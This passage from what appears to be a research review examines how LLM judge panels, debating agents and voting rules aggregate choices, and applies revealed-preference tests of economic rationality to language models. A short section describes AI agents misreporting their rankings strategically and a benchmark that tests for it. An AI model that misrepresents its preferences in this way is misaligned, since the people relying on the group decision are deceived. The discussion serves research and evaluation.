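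Panels that pool their grades into one number for each answer avoid this problem, but a single broken judge can distort an average grade. In *ROPOLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) found that some judges' replies didn't follow the required format, so the software recorded zeros. This happened in 0.6 percent of cases on one benchmark and 3.4 percent on another, and in up to 33 percent for the smallest judge. Their method treats each judge's grades for an answer, such as one for accuracy and one for clarity, as a single point. It then replaces the average with the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' points. With three judges, the method can tolerate one that is wildly wrong but not two.

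The researchers corrupted some grades to test the method. The method beat averaging by about 19 percent when the corrupted grades looked plausible individually but not together, and by far more when the errors were extreme. Averaging was better when the errors were small and random. Correlation between judges also limited these panels. Acharya and colleagues measured correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 and concluded that the benefit of adding judges levels off at two or three.

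### Comparing a panel's cycles with its members'

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the SAGE benchmark, which provides the closest thing to a direct comparison. It has 650 questions with six answers each. A judge sees all 15 pairs of answers in both orders, which gives 30 verdicts per question. One score is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes with the order. The other is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to give a consistent ranking, with ties allowed.

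Feng and colleagues tested a panel of three stronger judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B) and a panel of three weaker ones (Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1). Both panels scored better than their best member on both measures, by 2 to 15 percent. Most of the second score repeats the first, however, because every pair whose verdict flips with the order needs at least one change. Subtracting one change for each flipped pair leaves the following averages per question, accurate to about 0.01:

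| Panel and answers | Each member alone | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger judges, answers from six different models | 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Stronger judges, answers all from one model | 0.33, 0.32, 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Weaker judges, answers from six different models | 0.10, 0.04, 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Weaker judges, answers all from one model | 0.35, 0.34, 0.86 | 0.45 |

The advantage over the best member is much less clear here. On the similar answers, the stronger panel did about as well as Qwen3-235B, and the weaker panel did worse than two of its three members. The remainder also includes inconsistent ties, so it gives only an upper limit on cycles. Removing a strict cycle among pairs whose verdicts don't depend on the order requires reversing at least one pair, which takes two changes. So at most 11 percent of the questions with similar answers can contain such a cycle for the stronger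 panel, and at most 22 percent for the weaker one.

A limited search found no study that counts cycles both in a panel's majority verdicts and in each member's verdicts on the same items, though one may exist. Such a study would need an odd number of judges, all comparing the same complete set of pairs in both orders, with ties treated the same way for members and panel. It should then sort the triples by whether the panel's verdicts are cyclic and whether any member's are. Pooling has created a cycle where the panel is cyclic but every member is transitive, and has removed cycles where some members are cyclic but the panel is transitive. Reporting only the overall rates of cycles would hide both effects if they cancelled out. Where both the panel and some members are cyclic, repeating the vote among only the transitive members would help show whether the panel's cycle depends on the cyclic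 ones.

The study would also need to control for the number of votes. Nine judges may produce fewer cycles than one simply because pooling nine verdicts reduces noise, so the comparison should include nine samples from each judge. The study should choose the best member on one set of questions, test it on another, and check agreement with human ratings.

With eight answers, 200 questions and nine judges, one verdict per judge and order takes about 100,000 calls. The control takes nine times as many, but it could use fewer pairs. Pokharel and colleagues show that if researchers drop pairs at random, the share of cycles among the remaining complete triples is still an unbiased estimate. A first answer may not need any new calls. Qian and colleagues already have eight judges' verdicts on every pair of 16 summaries, which gives 56,000 triples for each criterion. With one judge left out to avoid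 tied votes, these verdicts would be enough to compare a panel of seven with its members.

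## Agents that debate and vote

Judges on a panel usually work alone, but agents in a debate system read each other's answers and can change their own before the group decides. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Each agent first answers the question independently. The system then sends every agent the question again, with the previous answers from some or all of the group, and the agent writes a new answer. After a fixed number of rounds, the system counts the latest answers as votes, and the most common one wins.

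In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) had three agents play experts, in roles that a model made up for each task. The agents speak in turn and remember at most two turns of messages. Under voting rules, they vote after the third round. A tie leads to another round of discussion, and the discussion stops after five rounds even without a decision. Under consensus rules, each agent instead states whether it agrees with the previous message, and the discussion ends when more than half, more than two thirds or all of them agree, depending on the rule.

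### What a ballot records

Suppose three agents vote for A, B and C, one vote each. Their full rankings could be ABC, BCA and CAB, which form a cycle, or ABC, BAC and CBA, in which case B beats both other options 2 to 1. The single-choice ballots are the same in both cases, so they can't show whether there is a cycle. They show that one option beats each of the others only if more than half the agents vote for it.

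Approval ballots, on which an agent marks every option it accepts, can't reveal a cycle. If A and B are compared by counting the agents who approve only one of them, the option with more total approvals always wins, and totals rank all the options in a single order. Kaesberg and colleagues also found that agents approved so many answers that 59 percent of the discussions using approval voting ended without a decision.

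Ranked ballots record each agent's preference between every pair of options, so they can reveal a Condorcet cycle in the group's majorities. But an agent that would choose A over B, B over C and C over A when asked about one pair at a time still has to rank the three in some order, so its ballot hides its own cycle. Because the format makes every ballot transitive, any cycle in the pairwise majorities must come from pooling, but the ballots can't show whether the group is less coherent than its members would be if asked about each pair separately.

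Few systems have collected rankings. Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making*, surveyed 52 multi-agent systems. In 23 of them, one agent or a small group made the decision, and the 13 that voted all used single-choice voting or some form of consensus.

### One set of ballots, three winners

The choice of rule can matter even when there is no cycle. Here seven agents rank four options:

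| Number of agents | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | B | C | D |
| 1 | A | C | D | B |
| 2 | B | C | D | A |
| 2 | C | D | B | A |

*Plurality* counts only first places, so A wins with three. The *Borda count* gives three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third, so C wins with 14 points to B's 12. B beats each of the others 4 to 3 in pairwise votes, which makes B the Condorcet winner.

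The pairwise majorities rank the options B, C, D, A, with no cycle, yet plurality picks A, which loses to every other option. Disagreement between voting rules is therefore not evidence of intransitivity. As with average ranks, a third option can also decide the result between two others. Without D, B wins the Borda count with 8 points to C's 7.

### Ranked ballots from copies of one model

Zhao and colleagues had ten copies of a model each rank the options of a multiple-choice question, without any discussion, and then applied several rules to the same ten rankings. They tested eight models on MMLU, on the harder MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Some of the accuracies, in percent, were:

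| Model and exam | One random ballot | Plurality | Borda | Minimax | Ranked pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, MMLU | 75.6 | 82.5 | 81.9 | 81.9 | 81.9 |
| GPT-3.5, MMLU | 60.8 | 65.9 | 65.6 | 65.6 | 65.6 |
| Llama-3-70B, MMLU | 73.3 | 73.9 | 73.7 | 73.9 | 73.9 |
| GPT-3.5, MMLU-Pro | 25.9 | 26.5 | 28.5 | 26.7 | 27.2 |
| GLM-4-9B, MMLU-Pro | 31.9 | 36.4 | 34.8 | 35.6 | 36.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, MMLU-Pro | 21.3 | 22.2 | 24.5 | 23.0 | 23.4 |

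*Minimax* picks the option whose worst pairwise defeat is smallest. *Ranked pairs* accepts the pairwise majorities one at a time, largest first, and skips any that would complete a cycle.

Voting helped some models a lot, but the choice among these four rules made little difference. The rules' accuracies were within one point of each other in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and exam. The largest spread was 2.3 points, for Llama-3-8B on MMLU-Pro. That is about six questions, because Zhao and colleagues could use a question only if all ten ballots were complete and in the right format, and only 261 of 1,400 questions qualified for that model.

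The last two columns give weak evidence about cycles. Minimax and ranked pairs both pick the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, so if their accuracies differ, some questions had no Condorcet winner. For GLM-4-9B on MMLU-Pro, the gap of 0.6 points implies at least two such questions out of 376. Cycles aren't the only possible cause, because ten voters can also split 5 to 5. The ballots would show whether there were cycles, but the study doesn't count them.

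The ballot format can also change the answers that agents give. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to score the options as well as rank them, its accuracy rose sharply, even with a single agent.

Wang, Wang and Huang (2025), in *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models*, pooled eight sampled responses from one model, each ending in a ranking of possible answers. They tried the Borda count, *instant runoff* (which repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first places) and a rule that gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. Compared with a vote over single answers, average accuracy on six question sets rose from 71.4 percent to between 76.2 and 76.7 percent for GPT-3.5, and from 86.9 to between 87.1 and 87.4 percent for GPT-4. Ties also became rarer, falling from 5.1 percent of questions to between 2.3 and 4.4 percent for Llama-3-8B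 on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions.

Asking for a ranking could itself produce some of the gain, since it may lead a model to evaluate the alternatives more thoroughly. Wang and colleagues tested this with single responses from Llama-3-8B and found no consistent benefit. But they used two question sets, and most of GPT-3.5's gain came from two others, on dates and scrambled words.

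Wang and colleagues explain instant runoff with an example that happens to contain a Condorcet cycle. Three responses rank the answers ABC, two rank them BCA and three rank them CAB. A beats B 6 to 2, B beats C 5 to 3, and C beats A 5 to 3. Instant runoff removes B and picks C, while the Borda count picks A. Both methods return a winner without showing the user that the majority preferences form a cycle.

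None of these accuracy gains measures transitivity, because an exam scores only the group's first choice. A group can rank the right answer first while the wrong answers form a cycle below it, or produce a transitive ranking with a wrong answer on top. Measuring transitivity would require counting the pairwise majorities in the ballots.

### Strategic ballots

Such a count would be misleading if agents misreported their preferences to get a better result. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, every deterministic voting rule for three or more options sometimes rewards such misreporting, unless the rule has a dictator or some option can never win.

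Suppose three agents' true rankings are ABC, BAC and CBA. B is the Condorcet winner and also wins the Borda count, with 4 points to A's 3 and C's 2. The first agent prefers A, so it moves B to last place and submits ACB. Every option then has 3 points, and A wins if the rule breaks ties alphabetically. The true preferences contain no cycle, but the submitted ballots do, because A beats C, C beats B and B beats A.

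A strategic ballot can also hide a cycle. If the true rankings are ABC, BCA and CAB, plurality with the same tie-break elects A. The second agent ranks A last, so it submits CBA instead, and C wins with two first places. C beats both other options on the submitted ballots, so those ballots show no cycle.

No one yet knows how often language models misreport their rankings to get a better winner. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this but reports no model results. The test gives a model an assigned ranking of the options, four other ballots, the voting rule and the tie-break order. The prompt may ask for an honest vote or for the best winner the model can get. A program then tries every ballot the model could submit and checks whether any of them would produce a winner higher in the assigned ranking than an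 honest vote would. The test has 600 elections with three to five options under five voting rules, and a misreport would help in exactly half of them. For comparison, a voter that submits random valid ballots gets a better winner in 22 percent of those 300 elections, ranging from 13 percent under the Borda count to 30 percent under instant runoff.

Strategic voting is probably a minor problem in the exam studies, where an agent has no reason to favour an answer it rates as wrong. It could matter much more for agents that have roles or goals of their own. One precaution is to collect rankings before telling the agents which voting rule will apply.

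### What debate adds to a vote

To separate the effect of talking from the effect of voting, Choi and colleagues compared a vote over five agents' first answers with a vote after two, three or five rounds of debate. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was:

| Model | One agent | Vote without debate | Best debate setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.9% |

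Qwen's result depends heavily on one benchmark. On simple arithmetic, the vote scored 99 percent and this form of debate scored 76 percent. On the other six benchmarks, debate was slightly ahead, with 73.4 percent to the vote's 73.2. Llama's result depends less on arithmetic, since the vote still leads by about two points when arithmetic is excluded. On professional medicine questions, all nine debate settings beat the vote with Qwen and none did with Llama. These results suggest that most of the improvement over a single agent comes from voting, and that debate sometimes adds a little and sometimes does harm.

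Choi and colleagues also model why debate adds so little. Each agent has a weight for each answer and picks an answer with probability proportional to its weight. With weight 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, an agent is right with probability 0.6. After each round, it adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer. If five such agents all hear each other, three of the five answers are right on average, which would make the weights 6 and 4. The expected probability of a right answer stays at 0.6 however many rounds they debate. Probability theorists call such a process a *martingale*.

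In this model the agents also become more alike, because they all update on the same answers. If the first round happens to go badly, it misleads all of them at once, which makes the final vote less valuable. With the numbers above, a majority of five is right 68.3 percent of the time before the debate and 66.7 percent after one round, although each agent is just as accurate as before.

The conclusion depends on assuming that a wrong answer is as persuasive as a right one. Where correct answers come with better arguments, debate should help. Choi and colleagues tried to favor correct answers by having agents keep any answer that matched the previous majority, or adopt the majority answer 30 percent of the time. Each change raised Qwen's average after two rounds from 73.3 to about 76.3 percent, still below the 76.9 percent for voting without debate.

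Longer discussions didn't help Kaesberg and colleagues' agents much either. On StrategyQA, a set of questions that require several reasoning steps, accuracy tended to fall as discussions got longer, apart from a jump at the tenth and last round. Accuracy tended to rise with the number of agents.

Their comparison of voting with consensus is harder to interpret. With Llama 3 8B, voting scored 13.2 points higher on average across three reasoning tasks, while consensus scored 2.8 points higher across three knowledge tasks. Two thirds of voting's lead on the reasoning tasks comes from a set of murder mysteries on which the model failed to follow the prompt under the consensus rules. The larger Llama 3 70B didn't have that problem, and the large gain disappeared. Voting also led to longer discussions, averaging 3.4 rounds before a decision compared with 1.4 for consensus.

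### Whether answers converge

Agents that debate tend to reach similar positions. *The Social Laboratory* (2025) reports 362 debates between Llama-3.2-3B agents that were not told to agree. Their final positions averaged 0.880 on a measure of similarity in meaning after three rounds, and 0.892 after seven. Two texts on the same question often score high anyway, but the arguments also became less varied as the debates went on.

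Kaesberg and colleagues found that agents often polished the first speaker's answer instead of proposing their own. Making every agent write its own first draft lowered the average similarity of final answers from 0.888 to 0.870 and raised accuracy on StrategyQA by 3.3 points. Letting agents see each other's solutions but not discuss them lowered similarity to 0.845 and raised accuracy by 7.4 points.

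Models can also defer to opinions that contain no information. Zhao and colleagues gave one extra agent a set of random ballots to read before it answered. Qwen-1.5-110B's accuracy on MMLU was 46.3 percent with these ballots, compared with 72.8 percent without them. Such deference could produce agreement without any exchange of evidence. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) examines this possibility by giving each agent only part of the evidence and an assigned yes or no position. It tests whether discussion combines the evidence or loses it as the agents move towards agreement.

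### Whether discussion prevents cycles

In research on human deliberation, the political philosopher Christian List and colleagues have proposed that discussion helps people agree on what an issue is about, even if they still disagree about what to do. If they come to arrange the options along the same line, their preferences become single-peaked, and majority voting can't produce a cycle.

If three agents rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which is a cycle. Suppose the third agent moves B above A during the discussion, so that its ranking becomes CBA. B now beats both A and C by 2 to 1, and the cycle is gone. The change isn't visible in the agents' chosen answers, because each agent's first choice is the same as before and a single-choice vote is still tied at one vote each.

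Plain conformity can remove the cycle too. If the third agent copies the first, the majority ranking becomes ABC. A general measure of similarity can't distinguish this from the change List and colleagues have in mind. Discussion can also create a cycle. A group with the rankings ABC, BCA and CBA has no cycle, but gets one if someone persuades the third agent to put A above B.

Simulations with simple programmed agents support the idea that conformity can make majority cycles less likely. In *Nature and statistics of majority rankings in a dynamical model* (2007), agents adopt the majority view among others whose rankings are close to theirs. If only very similar agents influence each other, nothing changes. When agents are influenced by a moderately wide range of others, transitive majorities become more likely, especially with many options. When the range is too wide, transitive majorities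 are hard to reach, and those that occur come from near-unanimous groups. *Finding shared decisions in stakeholder networks* (2016) adds a network of relationships between the agents and also finds that interaction can prevent cycles. Neither model shows that exchanging arguments would make preferences single-peaked.

A limited search found no test of the hypothesis with language models, though some experiments record suitable data. In *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (2026), five agents built on Qwen2.5-7B discuss three designs for universal health coverage for 20 rounds. After every turn, the system records the speaker's preferences over all three designs. One could use these records to check, for each round, whether the majority preference is cyclic and whether some option is never ranked last.

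Five random rankings of three options produce a cycle only 6.9 percent of the time, so the experiment would need several hundred committees to detect even a halving of that rate. The largest share of agents whose rankings fit a single ordering of the options along a line would probably be a more sensitive measure. The experiment would also need a control group of agents who rank the options twice without talking, because some rankings will change on a second attempt anyway.

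## Revealed-preference tests on models and on groups of models

Economists usually test whether choices are consistent by using purchases rather than direct comparisons. A shopper who buys one basket of goods turns down every other basket that would have cost no more, so a few dozen purchases at different prices imply hundreds of comparisons. Researchers can test a language model the same way by giving it a budget and the prices of two goods and asking what it would buy.

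Suppose a buyer has 6 to spend on two goods, with baskets written as (units of the first good, units of the second). At prices of 2 and 1, the buyer takes (3, 0), although (0, 3) would have cost only 3. At prices of 1 and 2, the buyer takes (0, 3), although (3, 0) would have cost only 3. Each time, the buyer paid twice what the other basket would have cost, so the two purchases form a cycle.

### GARP and the efficiency index

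Let x(t) be the basket bought at prices p(t), and let p·x be the cost of basket x at prices p. The purchase of x(t) reveals a preference for x(t) over x(s) if the buyer could also have afforded x(s):

p(t)·x(s) ≤ p(t)·x(t)

The preference is strict if x(s) would have cost less. Preferences can also form chains, from x(1) to x(2), from x(2) to x(3) and so on. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) says that if a chain leads from x(t) to x(s), then x(t) must not have been cheaper than x(s) when the buyer chose x(s):

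p(s)·x(t) ≥ p(s)·x(s)

GARP gives only a yes or a no. The Critical Cost Efficiency Index (CCEI) measures how serious the violations are. It counts a preference for x(t) over x(s) only if x(s) would have cost at most a fraction e of the money spent:

p(t)·x(s) ≤ e × p(t)·x(t)

The CCEI is the upper limit of the values of e, up to 1, at which no violations remain. In the example, each rejected basket cost half the budget, so the CCEI is 0.5. A CCEI of 0.95 means that some utility function ranks each chosen basket above every basket that was more than 5 percent cheaper.

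The CCEI depends only on the worst cycle, so a buyer who makes one bad pair of purchases can have the same score as a buyer who makes dozens. It can also miss a violation, as Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality*. If a buyer takes (3, 0) at prices of 2 and 1, and (2, 2) at prices of 1 and 2, the purchases violate GARP, because (2, 2) was affordable the first time and (3, 0) was cheaper the second time. But (2, 2) cost exactly 6 the first time, the same as (3, 0), so any e below 1 removes the revealed preference for (3, 0) over (2, 2), and the CCEI is 1. Andrews proves that such ties have probability zero if prices vary randomly and continuously, provided that the buyer always spends the whole budget and each choice depends only on the current prices and budget.

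### Afriat's theorem

The economist Sydney Afriat proved that purchases satisfy GARP exactly when some utility function explains them. The test in his theorem is whether there are numbers u(t) and positive numbers λ(t), one of each for every purchase, such that for all s and t:

u(s) − u(t) ≤ λ(t) × [p(t)·x(s) − p(t)·x(t)]

Here u(t) is the utility of basket x(t), and λ(t) is the value to the buyer of a little more money at that moment. If x(s) was cheaper than x(t) when the buyer chose x(t), the right-hand side is negative, so x(s) must have less utility. Going round a cycle would then require a basket to have less utility than itself. When such numbers do exist, they supply a utility function:

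U(x) = the smallest value, over all t, of u(t) + λ(t) × [p(t)·x − p(t)·x(t)]

This function is continuous, never falls when the buyer gets more of a good, and is concave, so the utility of a mixture of two baskets is at least the weighted average of their utilities. Krishnamurthy (2025) notes in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* that a finite list of purchases therefore can't show that a buyer's utility function lacks any of these properties. A computer can check GARP in time that grows with the cube of the number of purchases.

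GARP places no limit on what the buyer wants. A model that always splits its budget equally between two goods passes, and so does one that always spends everything on the first.

### Comparison with random choosers

A revealed-preference test can detect inconsistent choices only if some budget lines cross. If every budget were larger than the one before, no two purchases could contradict each other, because the basket bought from the larger budget would not have been affordable earlier.

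A buyer who picks a random point on each of the two budget lines above violates GARP only one time in nine. The lines cross at (2, 2), and a violation occurs if the buyer takes more than 2 units of the first good when it costs 2 and fewer than 2 units when it costs 1. Each of these choices has probability one third. With twenty-five budgets there are 300 pairs of purchases, so a random chooser has many more chances to do so. Because the chance of a violation depends on the budgets, researchers simulate random choosers on the actual budgets and report how many of them violate GARP.

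### GPT-3.5 as a shopper

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, ran the first such test on GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. In each run, the model divided 25 budgets of 100 points between two goods, with random exchange rates between points and goods. The pairs of goods, one for each of four domains, were two risky assets; money now and money in a month; money for the decision-maker and money for a stranger; and meat and tomatoes. The researchers did 100 runs per domain and gave people the same tasks. On these budgets, 99.9 percent of simulated random choosers violated GARP.

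| Domain | GPT-3.5 runs with no violation | Average CCEI, GPT-3.5 | Average CCEI, people | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, eleven options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 95 of 100 | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 89 of 100 | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Sharing | 81 of 100 | 0.997 | 0.967 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 92 of 100 | 0.999 | 0.963 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

GPT-3.5 was more consistent than people, but only with the original prompt, which gave prices as the number of units that one point buys. When Chen and colleagues gave the number of points that one unit costs, the average CCEI fell in every domain, even though the budgets were the same. It also fell when the model had to pick one of eleven listed baskets. People also became less consistent, but to a lesser degree. Telling GPT-3.5 to act as a woman, a child, or a person with a college education made no noticeable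 difference.

The model's estimated preferences suggest that it may score highly by simply dividing its points between the two goods in proportion to their exchange rates. If a point buys two units of meat or one of tomatoes, two thirds of the points go to meat. Chen and colleagues fitted a utility function with a weight α on one good and a parameter ρ for how readily the buyer swaps one good for the other. Under this function, the proportional split is the best purchase when both parameters equal 0.5. For GPT-3.5, α was between 0.50 and 0.51 in all four domains and ρ between 0.47 and 0.52. For people, α ranged from 0.51 to 0.74 and ρ from 0.33 to 0.98.

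GPT-3.5 may therefore have applied the same arithmetic rule to the numbers in the prompt, whether they stood for food or for a stranger's money. Such a rule satisfies GARP. It would also explain why the model did much worse when the prompt presented the same prices differently. The study doesn't test this explanation. It suggests that, with the reworded prompt, the model defaulted to equal splits, which are common in text about dividing things.

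### Later models and personas

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) repeated the risk and sharing tasks on four newer models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 had average CCEIs between 0.994 and 1.000. Of the two much smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.980 and 0.994, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.953 and 0.968. Only these two became less consistent when the models were offered a list of 21 options or when all 25 budgets were put into one prompt. In the normal procedure, the models could see their earlier choices, which may have helped them stay consistent.

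Scores this close to 1 make it hard to compare models. Andrews recommends tests with more goods and more budgets, since language models can answer thousands of questions at little cost. More goods matter because a buyer choosing among three or more can pass every pairwise check and still produce a longer cycle, whereas with only two goods every violation of GARP shows up in some pair of purchases.

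### Moral choices with prices

Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, used a much harder test on 39 models. Each model rated its agreement with five statements from 0 to 5, for example that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings, or to use personal data without consent for the benefit of society. A model couldn't answer freely, however. In each of 160 rounds, it had to pick one of 100 sets of answers, all of which satisfied a constraint such as:

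2q(1) + q(2) + q(3) + q(4) + q(5) = 12

Here, raising agreement with the first statement by one point requires giving up two points elsewhere. In other rounds, this two-for-one trade-off applied to a different statement, or some of the answers were measured down from 5 instead of up from 0.

No model satisfied GARP. Seror therefore compared each model's CCEI with those of 1,000 simulated choosers who picked randomly from the same sets. Two models, versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Sonnet, scored higher than 99 percent of the random choosers. Five more scored higher than 95 percent, and another two higher than 90 percent. If all 39 models had chosen at random, about two would have passed the 95 percent threshold, fewer than the seven that did. But for 30 models, the test couldn't rule out random choice even at the 90 percent threshold.

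The seven that passed weren't close to consistent either, since the lowest CCEI among them was 0.333. That score isn't comparable with scores on two-good budgets, because each round offered only 100 of the possible answers. The set that a perfectly consistent model ranked highest might have been missing, and its second-best choice could then count as a violation. Some models also replied that they were choosing at random, or picked the first option every time, which is equivalent to choosing at random when the options come in random order.

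### Testing the claim about specialised roles

In *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, Wen (2025) claims that giving a model an expert role makes it less rational. Wen gave OpenAI's o1-mini different instructions for each role and compared the results with figures attributed to Chen and colleagues:

| Subject | Runs of 25 choices | GARP violations | Average CCEI | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
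| People | 347 | 50 | 0.960 | −0.750 |
| GPT | 100 | 3 | 0.873 | −0.685 |
| Basic agent | 100 | 99 | 0.916 | −0.459 |
| Biotechnology expert | 100 | 88 | 0.127 | −0.175 |
| Economist | 100 | 100 | 0.298 | −0.369 |
| Basic agent (new) | 100 | 70 | 0.850 | −0.770 |

The violation counts, which seem to be numbers of runs, don't support the claim. The basic agent has no speciality, yet its GARP violation count was 99 in one version and 70 in the other, and the biotechnology expert's count of 88 falls between them. Wen emphasises the contrast with GPT's 3 violations, but that figure comes from a different model in a different study, so the difference can't be attributed to the roles.

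The GPT row is also inconsistent. Three violations can affect at most three of the 100 runs, and the other 97 would each have a CCEI of 1, so the average should be at least 0.97, not 0.873. In the original study, the baseline averages were 0.997 to 0.999, with violations in 5 to 19 runs.

The average CCEIs support the claim, at 0.127 and 0.298 for the experts against 0.916 and 0.850 for the basic agents. But the biotechnology figure of 0.127 is hard to believe. The twelve runs without violations contribute 0.12 to that average, so the other 88 must average less than 0.01. For a buyer who always spends the same full budget, the CCEI can't be lower than the smallest ratio between a good's price in one round and its price in another. An index below 0.01 would therefore require a price to change more than a hundredfold within a run. Unspent budgets or badly recorded answers seem more likely.

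Wen describes the last column as the correlation with human decisions, but this is implausible because the column's value for people themselves is −0.75. The column probably measures how far relative purchases fall as relative prices rise, for which the original study reports −0.67 to −0.83 in people. On that reading, the expert roles responded less to prices than the basic agents did. An expert with firm priorities could respond less to prices and still be perfectly consistent.

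Wang and colleagues provide better evidence, which is against an effect of roles. They gave their four models personas that included occupations, with lists of the tasks each job involves, and found no significant effect on the CCEI for any model in either domain. They didn't test o1-mini, so roles might still affect that model. Wen tested every role alone and lists the lack of multi-agent coordination as a limitation, so the table can't show how a biotechnologist and an economist would spend a budget together.

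### Two consistent agents with an inconsistent average

Two agents can each satisfy GARP and still violate it as a group. Suppose each of them decides how to spend a budget of 6, and the system buys the average of their baskets:

| | Prices 2 and 1 | Prices 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | (3, 0) | (2.4, 1.8) |
| Agent 2 | (1.8, 2.4) | (0, 3) |
| Average | (2.4, 1.2) | (1.2, 2.4) |

At the first prices, agent 1 could not have afforded its second basket, which would have cost 6.6. Its first purchase therefore reveals no preference over the second, and its choices contain no cycle. For the same reason, agent 2's second purchase reveals no preference over its first. But the average of the agents' second baskets would have cost only 4.8 at the first prices, and the average of their first baskets would also have cost 4.8 at the second prices. The group therefore chose each average basket when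 it could have bought the other for less, which is a cycle, and its CCEI is 4.8/6, or 0.8.

Afriat's inequalities give the same result. For agent 1, they require u(2) − u(1) to be at least 3λ(2) and at most 0.6λ(1). The values u(1) = 0, u(2) = 3, λ(1) = 5 and λ(2) = 1 satisfy both, and they give a utility function for a units of the first good and b of the second:

U(a, b) = the smaller of 10a + 5b − 30 and a + 2b − 3

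On both occasions, no basket within agent 1's budget has a higher value than the one it bought. Swapping a and b gives a utility function for agent 2. For the average, the inequalities require both u(2) < u(1) and u(1) < u(2), so no utility function exists.

When the first good becomes cheaper relative to the second, both agents in this example buy less of it relative to the second, which is unusual. If there are only two goods and agents never react this way, averaging their purchases from equal budgets can't create a violation.

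To see why, suppose an agent buys *a* units of the first good at prices of 2 and 1. If its ratio of the first good to the second doesn't fall when the prices change to 1 and 2, it then buys at least 2*a*/(4 − *a*) units of the first good. This bound equals 2 when *a* is 2, and its graph curves upwards. So if the agents buy an average of 2 units or more at the first prices, they buy at least as many on average at the second. A violation would require the average to fall, from at least 2 to at most 2. The same argument works for other prices.

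In the original experiment, GPT-3.5 bought relatively less of a good as its relative price rose, with average rank correlations between −0.95 and −0.99. Averaging the purchases of several models that behave this way would probably produce few revealed-preference violations. When the prices were reworded, the correlations ranged from −0.50 to 0.27, so the models' response to prices would protect much less against violations.

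### Medians and routing

A group with an odd number of members can also avoid the problem by taking the median amount of the first good and spending the rest on the second. If a third agent buys (2, 2) at both prices, the average still violates GARP, with a CCEI of 0.87, but the median is (2, 2) both times, which satisfies GARP.

With two goods, the median violates GARP only if some member does. A violation at these prices would require a majority of the agents to buy at least 2 units of the first good when it is expensive and a majority to buy at most 2 when it is cheap. Two majorities share at least one member, and that agent would also violate GARP. It can't have bought exactly 2 units both times, because one of the two medians must differ from 2. With three or more goods this argument fails, because the total cost of the separate medians may not equal the budget.

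Some systems send each request to one of several models instead of combining their answers. If such a router gives the first purchase to agent 1 and the second to agent 2, the system buys (3, 0) and then (0, 3). These are the two purchases from the start of this section, and their CCEI is 0.5, so routing does worse than averaging here. If the router swaps the agents, the system buys (1.8, 2.4) and then (2.4, 1.8), which satisfies GARP. A router that picks an agent at random for each purchase violates GARP in one case out of four.

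Seror's comparison of the models' moral views also bears on routing. Seror combined about 20 choices from each of the seven models that had passed the test and searched for the largest group of models whose combined choices satisfied GARP at e = 0.333, then removed that group and repeated the search among the rest. Over 500 random draws, pairs of models ended up in the same group 24 to 48 percent of the time.

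Two models can choose differently and still fit one utility function. Seror takes the result as a sign of a shared moral core, but that seems too strong because the threshold is lenient, and without the same figure for random choosers it is hard to tell whether 24 percent is high. The models also chose separately, so the analysis shows how well their choices fit together, not how they would decide as a group.

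### Testing for several rational members

Economists face the same problem with households. A couple's joint purchases can violate GARP even when both partners are consistent, because the weight given to each partner's wishes may change over time. The *collective model* of household choice therefore gives each member a separate utility function. It assumes only that the household's choices are efficient, meaning no other affordable division of goods would make one member better off without making another worse off.

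Krishnamurthy applies the same idea to radars and drones, to find out from their behaviour whether several of them are coordinating. The group is efficient if it divides its purchases so as to maximise a weighted sum of the members' utilities within the total budget:

μ(1)U(1) + μ(2)U(2) + … + μ(n)U(n)

The utility functions must stay the same from one purchase to the next, but the weights μ may change. The two agents pass this test because, with the utility functions above, their purchases are efficient if agent 2's weight is five times agent 1's at the first prices and one fifth of agent 1's at the second. If the weights had stayed fixed, the group would have been maximising one function of its total purchases, and the totals would have satisfied GARP. A GARP violation by consistent members of an efficient group therefore means that their relative influence changed.

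The collective test is easy to pass when an observer sees only the group's total purchases. A group with as many members as purchases cannot fail, since each member might have controlled the whole budget for one purchase. Knowing who received what makes the test stricter. If the observer sees every member's basket and each member cares only about its own, the group passes exactly when each member satisfies GARP.

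A developer can log what every agent wanted to buy, so this information is available for language models. But agents often propose different ways to spend one user's budget, instead of each buying something for itself. Those cases need a version of the model in which all members share the same basket.

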